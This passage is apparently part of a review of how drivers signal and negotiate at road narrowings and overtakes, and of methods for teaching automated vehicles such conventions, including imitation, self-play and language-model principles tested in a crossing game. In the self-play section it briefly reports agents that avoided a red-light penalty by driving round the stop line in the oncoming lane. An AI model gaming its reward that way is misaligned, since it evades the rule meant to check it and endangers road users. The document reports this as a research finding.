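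In 77% of the encounters in which anyone changed their behaviour, the driver who would go second changed first. This first change was nearly always to slow down or move to the side, and it mostly came 20 to 30 metres before the narrowing. The commonest sequences differed according to who went first:

| Driver who went first | Driver who went second |
|---|---|
| 42% kept a constant speed and drove straight on | 41% slowed and moved to the side |
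| 21% slowed, then accelerated | 25% slowed, moved to the side and stopped |

The driver who yields seems to do most of the communicating, and to do it early, while the other can often just carry on. An automated vehicle that is going to yield should therefore probably slow down or pull over well before it has to. But the figures don't prove that these movements decided who went first, because the researchers grouped the drivers by who went first and then looked back at what each had done. A driver who slowed for some other reason, and went second as a result, would look the same as one who slowed to yield.

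Quante, Gimm and Schießl (2023) analysed 209 encounters at a narrowing in Braunschweig. They found that the direction of travel mattered more than the order of arrival, and concluded that an informal rule had developed there. The driver who arrived second went first in 60% of the encounters, possibly in part because drivers from the north had to watch for traffic from a side road. Rettenmaier, Requena Witzig and Bengler had earlier found, in *Interaction at the Bottleneck* (2019), that whoever arrived first usually went first. "First come, first served" may therefore be a sensible starting assumption at an unfamiliar narrowing, but a vehicle should be ready to drop it where local drivers do something else.

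### How indicators and horns get their meaning

Drivers in the overtaking recordings use the indicator for different purposes. The commuter behind the trailer switched it on as he was about to move. In a German lesson on a country road, an instructor had her learner indicate behind a tractor before they had checked that the oncoming lane was free. Deppermann and colleagues read this early signal as a request to overtake. The slow-driving learner in Sweden indicated right to invite the car behind to pass. On the race circuit, the slower driver indicated to show that they had seen the faster one.

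Other drivers use the situation to work out which of these is meant. A right indicator normally suggests a turn, but on the Swedish road there was nowhere to turn. The driver behind could still have thought the car was about to pull over or would keep going slowly. Overtaking made sense in either case, so the signal could work without that driver knowing exactly what it meant.

Sideways movement depends just as much on context. A driver who edges towards the middle behind a tractor gets a better view and shows those behind that they mean to overtake first. Where the road narrows, a driver who stays in the middle appears to be claiming the right to go first. Youssef and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers took pulling in to the side as a sign that the other driver intended to yield. One reason this cue works well may be that people are poor at judging from an oncoming car's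 speed alone how soon it will reach them.

A horn is even harder to interpret by itself, since everyone nearby can hear it. In *A bip, a beeeep and a beep beep*, Laurier, Muñoz and colleagues (2020) used about 18 hours of dashcam video to study how drivers in Chennai, India, use the horn. Drivers varied the length of the sound and repeated it in different patterns. They used it to make others aware of them, to ask someone to move, to warn of a collision, and to make or clarify an offer. People could tell whom a beep was for, and why, from its timing and the positions of the vehicles.

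In one episode, a driver on a dual carriageway gives two very short beeps while approaching a group of vehicles from behind. Drivers in Chennai often leave enough room beside them for others to pass through the middle of a group, and the beeps let those ahead know that someone is about to do so. This partly makes up for the asymmetry of overtaking, because the drivers in front can hear the horn without looking in a mirror.

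In what Laurier and colleagues call "quieter places", drivers mostly sound the horn to reprimand someone. A vehicle that had learned only from such places might treat the two beeps as a complaint and brake while the driver behind was relying on it to keep a steady speed. The Chennai recordings provide more evidence about sounding a horn than about hearing one, because the dashcam's microphone hardly picked up other vehicles' horns.

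### Close analysis and counting

Counting tends to hide these differences. An observer ticking a box for "indicator used" would make the same mark for the commuter, the German learner behind the tractor and the Swedish learner who wanted to get rid of the car behind. The observer would record nothing when the second commuter reached for the indicator and gave up, or when the woman in the merging lane chose not to brake.

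Counts can also be misleading because of how signals are categorized. The Braunschweig researchers counted 838 signals and reported that nearly all were implicit. But 466 of the 838 consisted of keeping a constant speed or driving straight ahead, so implicit cues were bound to dominate. The rarity of hand gestures is more informative. Only five signals were hand gestures, and three of those came after the drivers had passed, presumably as thanks.

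Close analysis can't show how often drivers behave in a given way. Deppermann and colleagues chose episodes to show the range of what drivers do, and they don't report how many overtakings the 460 hours contain. One driver's refusal to make room for a truck shows that drivers can see such a move as queue-jumping, but not what share of drivers would refuse. Most of the hours come from Swedish driving lessons, so even a complete count would not represent ordinary traffic.

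The cameras also limited what the analysts could observe. They filmed the people in only one car, so the analysts could see that a learner failed to notice an overtaker but had to infer what the driver of the trailer car noticed. The analysts usually judged where someone was looking from head movements, and a driver's feet were generally out of view. Drivers who are alone have nobody to complain to, so their silence doesn't mean they approve.

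A researcher can use the episodes to decide what to measure. They suggest, for instance, that it matters how long a driver signals before pulling out, and whether oncoming traffic is still in the way when the signal starts. A camera on a bridge over a country road could record both for hundreds of overtakings, along with whether the driver in front slowed down, sped up or moved over in response.

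## Learning a convention from human behaviour

Where the road narrows, an agent has to know the local convention, for example that the car nearer to the gap goes first, and judge what the oncoming driver is about to do. It can learn the convention from past encounters because the same convention applies to everyone who drives there. The oncoming driver's intention is specific to that driver and lasts a few seconds, so the agent has to infer it from the car's movement.

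Suppose that nine in ten drivers yield to the nearer car, and that the agent is nearer. Knowing this convention, the agent is 90% confident that the other driver will yield, which is more than the 85% it needs to go first under the payoffs of the narrowing game. Suppose also that 20% of drivers who yield and 90% of drivers who go have not slowed by 20 metres from the gap. If the other driver hasn't slowed by then, the agent's confidence drops to 67%, and it should wait. If the driver has slowed, its confidence rises to 99%. An agent that didn't know the convention and started from even odds would reach only 89% after seeing the same braking.

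### How many encounters an agent needs

An agent may need very few encounters to identify a convention. Suppose it knows that either the nearer or the farther car goes first, and that 90% of people follow whichever rule applies locally. If it watches five encounters and adopts the rule that most of them fit, it chooses correctly whenever at least three of the five follow the convention. The probability of that is

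10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991,

or about 99%. A single encounter would give 90%.

Weaker conventions take longer to identify. If only 70% of people follow the rule, the agent will identify it correctly from five encounters 84% of the time, and needs about 30 encounters to reach 99%. Quante and colleagues found that the second driver to arrive at the Braunschweig narrowing went first in 60% of encounters. A sample of five encounters there would show the correct majority only 68% of the time.

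The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent, so five cars that follow each other through the gap don't count as five encounters. It further assumes that the encounters make it possible to distinguish a rule based on distance from one based on size, and that the agent already knows which two rules to compare. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the candidate rules, which the methods below do in different ways.

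| Method | Data it needs | What it optimises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Many recordings of people's actions | Probability of the recorded actions | Small errors lead to unfamiliar situations |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recordings and a list of things people may care about | Fit between an inferred reward and the recordings | Different rewards, or different conventions, fit equally well |
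| Planning with social value orientation | A learned reward and a few seconds of the other driver's movement | A weighted sum of both drivers' rewards | The estimate is poor until the drivers affect each other |
| Self-play | A simulator and a reward, but no recordings | Reward when playing with copies | It may settle on a convention that people don't use |

### Imitation learning

The most direct method is to copy people. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a neural network receives recordings of what a driver could observe and what the driver did next. Training adjusts the network's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to maximise

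Σ log π(a | o),

where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a after the observation o. If the recordings contain enough narrowings, the network will tend to yield where people yield, without anyone having to state the rule.

When the network drives, a slight steering error puts the car somewhere that no recorded driver went, so the next action is more likely to be wrong as well. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions a second, has a 1% chance of going off course at each one, and never recovers. In a nine-second encounter, it will spend an average of about 31 of its 90 decisions off course. If the encounter lasts twice as long, that number roughly triples, to about 97 of 180.

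One fix is to let the agent drive, ask an expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. This method is called DAgger (dataset aggregation). *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines it with self-play to train agents that drive from camera images, because cloning alone relies on a fixed, narrow set of human demonstrations.

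Another remedy is more data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested versions of SMART, a model that predicts the next movements of road users much as a language model predicts the next word. Each version controlled one car in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. SMART caused a collision in 12.5% of scenes when trained on 30 minutes of human driving, 3.3% when trained on 30 hours, and 1.6% when trained on 52 days. All versions had received extra training to reduce drift.

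Imitation also works poorly when people hesitate. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to imitate people playing a cooking game in pairs. The agents sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck agent move at random. A driving agent trained by imitation could get stuck in the same way where the road narrows, since recordings contain few deadlocks to learn from.

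A clone also copies people's faults, such as drivers' bias in which pedestrians they yield to.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding behaviour that earns a high reward. It starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it reasonable. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features such as delay, comfort and distance from other cars, and the method looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

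People don't always choose the best trajectory, so the method needs a rule that allows for lapses. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory u rises with the exponential of its total reward G:

P(u) ∝ exp(G(u)).

If waiting is worth 2 and going is worth 1, a driver waits with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. The method runs this calculation in reverse, so if drivers in similar recordings wait 73% of the time, waiting must be worth about one unit more than going.

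A reward learned from recorded driving can still apply on a road with a different layout, where copying the recorded steering would be useless. But several rewards can explain the same recordings. A driver who slows early may want to save the other driver time or avoid damage to their own car, and these motives lead to different behaviour towards a pedestrian.

A more basic problem with conventions is that an agent could recover the payoff table of the narrowing game perfectly and still not know which rule people follow, because the payoffs favour neither rule. If the designer adds "yielded to the nearer car" as a feature, the method can learn a weight for it. But that weight represents the convention as a personal taste, so the agent may keep yielding to nearer cars in a town where nobody else does.

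### Planning with social value orientation

People also differ in how much they care about others. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, expresses this as an angle φ. Schwarting and colleagues use it to combine a driver's own reward r₁ with the other driver's reward r₂:

g₁ = cos(φ) r₁ + sin(φ) r₂.

At 0° only the driver's own reward counts, and at 90° only the other's does. At 45° the two count equally, and at −45° the driver wants to do better than the other. Applied to the payoffs of the narrowing game, the formula gives these thresholds for going:

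| Angle | Name | How sure the driver must be that the other will yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Egoistic | 85% |
| 45° | Prosocial | 88% |
| 90° | Altruistic | 92% |
| −45° | Competitive | Goes in any case |

More considerate drivers need to be surer before they go, but the angle doesn't determine who should go. Even two complete altruists would need a convention, because each would prefer the other to go first and both would be worse off if both waited.

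The last row shows a weakness of the formula. A crash lowers each driver's reward by 10, so a driver who subtracts the other's reward from their own counts the crash as zero, and would go even if the other car were certain to go too. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) describes the general problem, which is that avoiding a collision benefits both parties and is therefore hard to assign to either one's reward.

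Schwarting and colleagues' program estimates another driver's angle by testing many candidates. For each one, it predicts how the driver would move if both drivers were responding as well as they could to each other. It then favours the angle whose prediction best fits the driver's actual movement, and repeats the process as new observations arrive.

The researchers tested this on 92 merges from recordings of a busy US highway. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modelling the drivers as selfish players who respond to each other reduced the squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the best single angle for the whole encounter reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the encounter by 25%.

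In one of these merges, the driver in the main lane left no room, then dropped back to let the other car in, then closed the gap again. The estimated angle went from egoistic to prosocial and back within seconds. A stable personality doesn't change that fast, so the angle seems mainly to summarize what the driver is doing at the moment. It is therefore useful for reading intentions but gives the agent little information about local conventions.

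The agent's estimate of how a driver treats others can come too late, because a driver with an empty road ahead gives no evidence of it. In a simulated merge where the researchers had set the other driver's angle to 80°, the estimate was inaccurate until the two cars began to affect each other. At a narrowing, the agent may not have a reliable estimate by the time it has to decide whether to slow down.

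Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. But even a considerate driver may push in when running out of lane. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, object to labelling drivers as selfish or altruistic because behaviour depends heavily on how urgent the trip is. They instead count how often a driver violates others' right of way. This measure is closer to a social norm, though someone still has to define who had the right of way.

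Computing how two drivers will respond to each other also takes time. Schwarting and colleagues simplified the problem so that a car could solve it while driving. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies the same formula to a car meeting a pedestrian, and still describes that kind of calculation as long and complex. Schwarting and colleagues' simplified version searches for a solution near its starting point, so where two solutions are stable, as at the narrowing, the result may depend on where the search began.

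### Why self-play alone is not enough

In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. This method produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy that is stable against its own copy is safe against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes only help the agent.

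Carroll and colleagues explain that cooperation differs from competition because a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players. They mention agents that learned the card game Hanabi together and came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. The code worked between the agents, but no human partner would have understood it straight away.

At the narrowing, self-play begins with copies of the agent that act more or less at random. If they happen to go slightly more often when they are nearer, yielding to the nearer car starts to bring more reward, which makes going when nearer more rewarding too. The opposite rule can develop in the same way. Both rules bring the same reward, so self-play arrives at the local convention half the time, and further practice only makes the agent more consistent in whichever rule it has learned.

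With these payoffs, if each car is nearer half the time and everyone else follows the local rule, an agent with the same rule averages 1.5 per encounter. An agent with the opposite rule averages −5, because both cars go in half the encounters and both wait in the other half. The expected result of self-play is therefore −1.75, the average of the two, whereas an agent that always yielded would average 0.5. These figures overstate the danger, because a real agent would usually brake when it saw the other car coming. Still, an agent that knows it may have learned the wrong convention does better to yield.

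Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, demonstrated the problem in a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for each collision. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups adopted the convention of keeping left and others that of keeping right. An agent scored much lower when placed in a group with the other convention.

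Their remedy was to add a few observations of the group that the agent was about to join. During self-play, the agent maximises

expected reward + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum covers the observed pairs of a situation s and an action a, and λ sets how much they count. The second term is behaviour cloning. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to steer self-play to the right convention. Cloning failed with the same 20, because they don't show how to drive. Self-play supplies the skill, and the observations only have to decide between two ways of using it.

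The observations can also lead an agent to a convention that self-play would hardly ever find. In a second game, two agents could each collect plants for a reward of 1, or catch a stag together for 5 each. Hunting alone earned nothing, so agents that began by acting randomly learned to stick to plants, and no run of ordinary self-play produced a pair of hunters. An agent given a moderate number of observations of a hunter often learned to hunt.

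The method assumes that the group has already settled on a stable convention. This was true of the trained agents in these experiments, but it may not be true of people at a real narrowing.

### Agents that practised without people

Carroll and colleagues tested AI agents with human partners in their version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. They then trained one agent to play with this model, and others to play with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents.

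The agents that had never practised with a human model played very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a second clone that the researchers had kept for testing. In games with 60 people, the agent trained with the first clone scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

One kitchen had a ring-shaped corridor. The self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round it in one particular direction at each stage of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. The agent trained with the clone took the shorter route when it was carrying a plate to the pot, but tended to adapt to the person when it was bringing onions.

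The difference was smaller with people than with the test clone, probably because people learned to work around a partner that didn't adapt. An evaluation that measures only the joint score would attribute some of the benefit of their effort to the agent. Other drivers may likewise compensate for a driving agent that follows the wrong convention, preventing collisions that would have revealed the problem.

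Later work on the same game tried to prepare agents for many kinds of partner. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent that had practised with deliberately different conventions played with 25 people and was the only one of four agents to score higher than an expert human partner did. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) points out that variety among high-scoring partners isn't enough. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, an agent that had practised only with partners who maximised their score added onions and ruined the order. A driver who takes a slower route to avoid a difficult turn could confuse an agent in the same way.

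### Keeping self-play close to people

The methods of 2025 and 2026 build on Lerer and Peysakhovich's idea and use far more simulated driving. Cornelisse and colleagues first train a clone, which they call the anchor, on a small amount of human driving. They then train a new policy by self-play and subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it moves away from the anchor. Apart from this penalty, the reward is 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

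The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ τ(a | o) log [τ(a | o) / π(a | o)],

where τ is the anchor, π is the policy in training and the sum runs over the possible actions. Suppose the anchor yields 90% of the time at a certain narrowing. A policy that also yields 90% of the time has no penalty. One that yields half the time has a penalty of 0.37, and one that yields 1% of the time has a penalty of 3.8. The policy can therefore improve on people's driving in small ways but pays heavily for never doing what people usually do. Where two conventions earn the same reward, even a small penalty can decide between them.

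The tests used the same recorded scenes as for SMART. The realism score measures how closely the driving resembles people's.

| Method | Human driving used | Collisions caused | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

SMART drove most like people but caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored policy, so resemblance to people is a poor measure of safety. The anchored policy's collisions were also less severe than those under self-play alone, with 2% involving a change of speed above 15 mph, compared with 23%. The anchored policy kept longer gaps, yielded more at intersections and took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for self-play alone.

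These results do not show how well the policy negotiates. The other road users repeated what they had done in the recording, whatever the agent did. A driver who had yielded would yield again even if the agent gave no sign of wanting to go, and one who had gone first would not react if the agent edged forward. The researchers also tested the policy with copies of itself and with simple simulated drivers that do react, but not with people. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, its collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

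Thirty minutes is also only about 200 scenes of nine seconds. That seems enough to convey a human pace and ordinary caution, but it may not include a single narrowing. A designer who cares about a particular convention should collect encounters in which it matters and, before starting self-play, check that the anchor has learned it.

*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model trained on human driving as the anchor. Its policy earns an extra reward for actions that the model rates as likely for a human driver, and is penalised for moving away from the model. A large model's training data covers more unusual situations than the half hour of driving used to train a clone. But running the model at every step takes a lot of computation, and Cornelisse and colleagues say that this limited SPACeR to 1 billion steps of practice, compared with 20 billion in their own work.

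### Moving to another city

An anchor policy carries the conventions of the place its training data came from. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that had imitated drivers in Boston and had it practise on a map of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The agent used no recordings of driving in Singapore, only the map and general facts such as speed limits and traffic density. During practice, a penalty kept the agent close to its anchor, the Boston policy.

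The Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of the Singapore scenes before this practice, and in more than 90% afterwards. Its realism score, which compares it with drivers in Singapore, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

The agent could learn to keep left because the map includes the direction of traffic in each lane. A map doesn't show who goes first at a narrowing, or whether drivers flash their headlights to yield or to claim priority. The agent would probably keep Boston's habits for such conventions where they still worked among its copies, and it would have no way to discover that people in Singapore do something else. A few local encounters could correct this, as could horns and complaints after deployment.

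Large models trained on driving in many places reduce the need for local data but don't remove it. According to Wang and colleagues, the British company Wayve has shown that such a model can drive in a new city without further training if the traffic there resembles the traffic in its training data. The model still needs local demonstrations where traffic patterns are clearly different.

### Self-play without human recordings

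Other researchers avoid human recordings. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that an imitation penalty prevents self-play from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without human trajectories, giving each type its own rewards, goals and way of moving. An earlier system of this kind, Gigaflow, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, though Cornelisse and colleagues note that it needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally.

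In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and examined which rules their agents had picked up. The agents had no reward for stopping at stop signs, because most stop lines in Tartu only require drivers to yield. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations in a standard simulator. In 62% there was nobody to yield to, in 24% the agent stopped for another vehicle but before or after the line, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

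So self-play had mostly taught the agents to yield, which prevents collisions, but not to stop at an empty junction, where stopping earned no reward. The agents received a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light, but some avoided the penalty by driving round the line in the oncoming lane.

The agents also sometimes got stuck when they pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked and then did nothing further, which is the "both yield" outcome of the narrowing game. The simulator controlled the oncoming car, which had not trained with the agent. A human driver might have ended the standoff by reversing or waving.

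More exploration may well make such agents safer and better at getting out of deadlocks. But they can't learn from it which of two equally good conventions people in Tartu use, because nothing in the simulation depends on that choice. That information has to come from people, through recordings, a reward term that a designer writes, or a rule on the map.

### Language models and social reasoning

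Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave in traffic, so they may have learned a convention that an agent has never observed. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball that rolls into the street. A model that predicts a child will follow can slow the car before anyone appears. Yu, Sun and colleagues consider the unwritten protocols of traffic the main barrier to higher levels of automation, and see language models as a promising way to deal with them.

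A language model may deliberate too slowly to respond to another driver in time. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second. In the Braunschweig recordings, the first driver to respond mostly did so 20 to 30 metres before the narrowing, so a model that deliberated for two seconds would often answer after that point. Yu and colleagues describe the conflict between slow deliberation and control within milliseconds as unresolved. The language model could work out in advance which conventions are likely on the road ahead, while a faster system interprets the other driver's movements.

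A language model's knowledge of a place also depends on what people have written about it. Wang and colleagues discuss LLaDA, a system that uses a language model to read local traffic codes and correct a car's plans. They expect it to handle explicit rules well but to struggle with behaviour that depends on the shape of the road and that no traffic code describes. Who goes first at a particular narrowing is an example.

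The evidence so far comes mostly from simulation. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications up to May 2026 and found that systems that plan with language models still lack verifiable safety guarantees in open traffic. A designer can still use a language model to suggest candidate rules, such as priority by distance, size or direction of travel, and then use a few filmed encounters to choose among them.

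## Stating a convention as measurable principles

An agent trained on recordings or by self-play may follow a convention that no one can state, because the rule is spread over the weights of a neural network. A designer can instead work out what separates good encounters from bad ones, state it as a few principles with a measure for each, and give these to the agent. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this at Tsinghua University with a pedestrian and a car on a computer screen.

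### The game and its score

The researchers put 96 adults in groups of three. In each encounter, one player controlled the pedestrian and another the car, both heading for the same crossing point on fixed straight paths. They could only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Meanwhile, the third player played against a simple program, and nobody knew who their opponent was. Each encounter lasted about six seconds, and the groups produced 3,456 encounters between two people.

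Each player began with 50 points and lost 16.7 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 were gone. The first player to cross gained another 50. After a collision, the car's player ended with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150. If the car accelerated for one second and crossed first while the pedestrian kept a steady speed, the car's player scored 83 and the pedestrian's scored 50.

As at the narrowing, the players do best when one goes first and the other yields, but the score doesn't determine who should go first. The starting positions and speeds often hinted at who should. In the balanced start, both would have reached the crossing point after 10 seconds at their initial speeds. In the start that most favoured the pedestrian, the pedestrian would have needed 7.8 seconds and the car 13.3.

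### Sorting good encounters from bad

Yang and colleagues compared encounters by the two players' combined score. They divided the range of scores possible without a collision into three equal parts, split each part by who went first, and put collisions in a separate group.

Without a collision, the combined score is 150 minus the points both players lost for changing speed. It ranges from 50 to 150, and the top third begins at about 117. To reach the top third, the two players together must have spent less than two seconds changing speed. A "good" encounter in this study is therefore one the players settled with few adjustments.

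In a typical encounter from the top group, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In the middle group, both accelerated before one slowed to yield. In the lowest group, both accelerated and then both slowed. The sorting produces part of this pattern, since two players who kept changing speed couldn't have got into the top group.

A different score would have picked out different encounters. This one does not penalize time, although real drivers mind waiting. A car that brakes to a stop from its usual starting speed loses about 8 points for braking and nothing for the wait that follows.

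### Three principles and their measures

**Outcome predictability** means that both players can tell early how the encounter will end. To measure it, the researchers trained a small neural network on the human games. From the last second of movement, it estimates the probabilities p that the pedestrian goes first, that the car goes first, or that they collide. The uncertainty is the entropy of these three probabilities, in bits:

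h = −Σ p log₂ p.

The entropy is about 0.54 bits when the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when all three are equal. Entropy fell quickly in the best encounters and stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision.

Yang and colleagues add up the entropy over the whole encounter and set a threshold of 5.27, halfway between the upper quartile of the best group and the lower quartile of the middle group. At maximum uncertainty, an encounter reaches the threshold after 3.3 seconds. The sum can only rise, so even a fairly clear encounter will reach the threshold if it lasts long enough.

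The threshold also depends on how the researchers process the network's estimates. They flatten the probabilities before calculating the entropy, to damp short fluctuations. An estimate of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 becomes roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which raises its entropy from 0.54 to 1.47 bits. The figure of 5.27 would therefore be meaningless to a designer who didn't use the same network and the same flattening.

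**Value alignment** means that one player claims priority while the other gives way. (The term has a different meaning in AI safety.) Each player's attitude is expressed as an angle, taken from social value orientation and limited here to between 0° (egoistic) and 90° (altruistic). The attitudes are complementary when the two angles add up to about 90°. A smaller sum means that both players are racing, and a larger sum means that both are holding back. The sum settled quickly at 90° in the best encounters and stayed below 90° in collisions.

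Schwarting and colleagues inferred the angle from the choices it would best explain. Yang and colleagues calculate it directly from speeds, and their formulas imply that

tan θ₁ × tan θ₂ = exp(−(d₁ + d₂)),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two angles and d₁ and d₂ state how far each player's current speed is above the average, on a scale that makes pedestrian and car comparable. Two angles add up to 90° exactly when the product of their tangents is 1, which happens here when d₁ + d₂ = 0. One player may be fast and the other equally slow, as the principle intends. But the sum is also 90° if both move at average speed, even when they are about to arrive together. The measure shows whether the two speeds balance, and says little about how much either player cares about the other.

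**Advantage awareness**, which has no formula, means the players recognise who is better placed to go first. The player favoured by starting position and speed went first more often, and position had the stronger effect. From the same start, the car went first more often than the pedestrian, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the car's smaller collision penalty. They therefore recommend that a player with a better start should accelerate in the first second, and any other player should hold their speed. After that, the car should be more assertive and the pedestrian more cautious.

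### Five language models against recorded players

Language models answer too slowly to play this game live, so Yang and colleagues first tested them on recordings. They picked 6,924 moments at which a person had sped up, slowed down or held a steady speed. At each moment, a model replaced that person for two seconds and chose a target speed every half second, while the other player's movement came from the recording. The network that predicts outcomes estimated the risk of a collision and the chance that the model's player would go first. The table compares the results with those of the people the models replaced.

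| Model | Unaided | Given the three principles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Llama-4-Maverick | Higher collision risk, no better chance of going first | Lower collision risk, same chance of going first |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Higher collision risk, better chance of going first | No higher collision risk, better chance of going first |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Lower collision risk, worse chance of going first | Lower collision risk, and the smallest loss in going first of any prompt |

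Telling the models to predict the other player's movement before choosing their own barely changed the mix of actions each model chose in the crossing game. The idea comes from turn-based games. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner who alternated between two options, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), predicting the partner's move first improved coordination significantly.

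Telling the models to prioritize avoiding a collision over going first reduced the risk, but they then went first less often than people did.

The models given the principles did better than those given either instruction, but the comparison was uneven because only they also received the running entropy and both players' angles. The entropy came from the same network that scored the test, so these models had access to part of what the test measured. The recorded player couldn't react, so the researchers stopped after two seconds. All five models are lightweight, chosen partly to mimic the time pressure on people, so the results don't show how the strongest models would do.

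The prompt printed in the study's supplement also mistakenly quadruples the car's penalty for changing speed. By that figure, accelerating from 3 to 6 metres per second would lose the car the full 50 points it could gain by going first. The true penalty is 16.7 points. All the prompts share this error, but only the one with the principles also includes advice for a well-placed player to accelerate. Unaided, DeepSeek held its speed at 66.5% of the sampled moments, compared with a third for people, and the principles reduced this to 43.6%. Some of that improvement may have come from counteracting the error in the penalty.

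### Live games with people

For the live test, Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each of the four prompts. They then had 24 new people play 18 encounters against each copy, without telling them that their opponents were programs. The copies received only positions, speeds, distances, times and their own role, not the entropy or the angles, so this test avoids the first test's uneven information.

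The copy with the principles reached nearly four times the combined score of the unaided copy and 43% more than pairs of people. The published ratios and individual scores imply roughly these averages:

| Who played the human | Own score | Human partner's score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided copy | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Copy told to infer intent | 47 | 31 | 79 |
| Another human | 41 | 41 | 83 |
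| Copy told to avoid risk | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Copy given the principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |

The copy told to infer intent did well, but its human partners did worse than they would have with another person. The copy given the principles gained more than any other copy, and its partners were also better off.

Caution alone accounts for much of the gain over human pairs. The copy told to avoid risk scored about 28% more than human pairs, a gain of 23 points. The copy with the principles scored 36 points more than human pairs, so the principles added 13 points. That is a useful improvement over a simple instruction to be careful, but much smaller than "nearly four times" suggests.

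The size of the gain also depends on the penalties the designers chose. A collision brings the combined score down to −250, so a few collisions can outweigh many small differences in skill. If the copy with the principles never crashed, and human pairs matched its score whenever they avoided a crash, human pairs would have to collide in only about 10% of encounters to produce the whole gap. With penalties half as large, the same play would put the copy ahead by 25% instead of 43%.

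People crossing a real road have much stronger reasons to avoid a collision than players at a keyboard. The players also had a reason to compete. The researchers paid them by final rank, with twice as much for the top as for the bottom, so one player could gain from another's loss. Yang and colleagues nevertheless leave competitive angles out of their measure, arguing that the task gives no incentive to compete.

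The human groups also varied widely. Players averaged 13 points against each other in the weakest group of three and 64 in the strongest. Pairs in the strongest group therefore had an average combined score of 128, higher than that of the copy with the principles. Perhaps that group had settled on a convention over its 108 rounds, although one reckless player can also lower a whole group's scores. The 3,456 encounters are not independent, because members of a group meet repeatedly. But even if each group counts as a single observation, the 95% interval for the human average is only about 74 to 92, so the copy's advantage over the average human pair is unlikely to be due to chance.

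A high score doesn't show that people liked their partner. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a game in which partners develop short shared descriptions. Prompting GPT-5 to behave more like a person made messages in human-AI pairs as short as those between two humans, but participants still rated human partners higher on every question. Yang and colleagues report scores but no such ratings. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of their study.

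### Which principles matter

The researchers also gave DeepSeek the principles one or two at a time. In the test against recordings, each principle lowered the collision risk when added alone, and all three together lowered it most. Advantage awareness contributed least and added nothing in some combinations.

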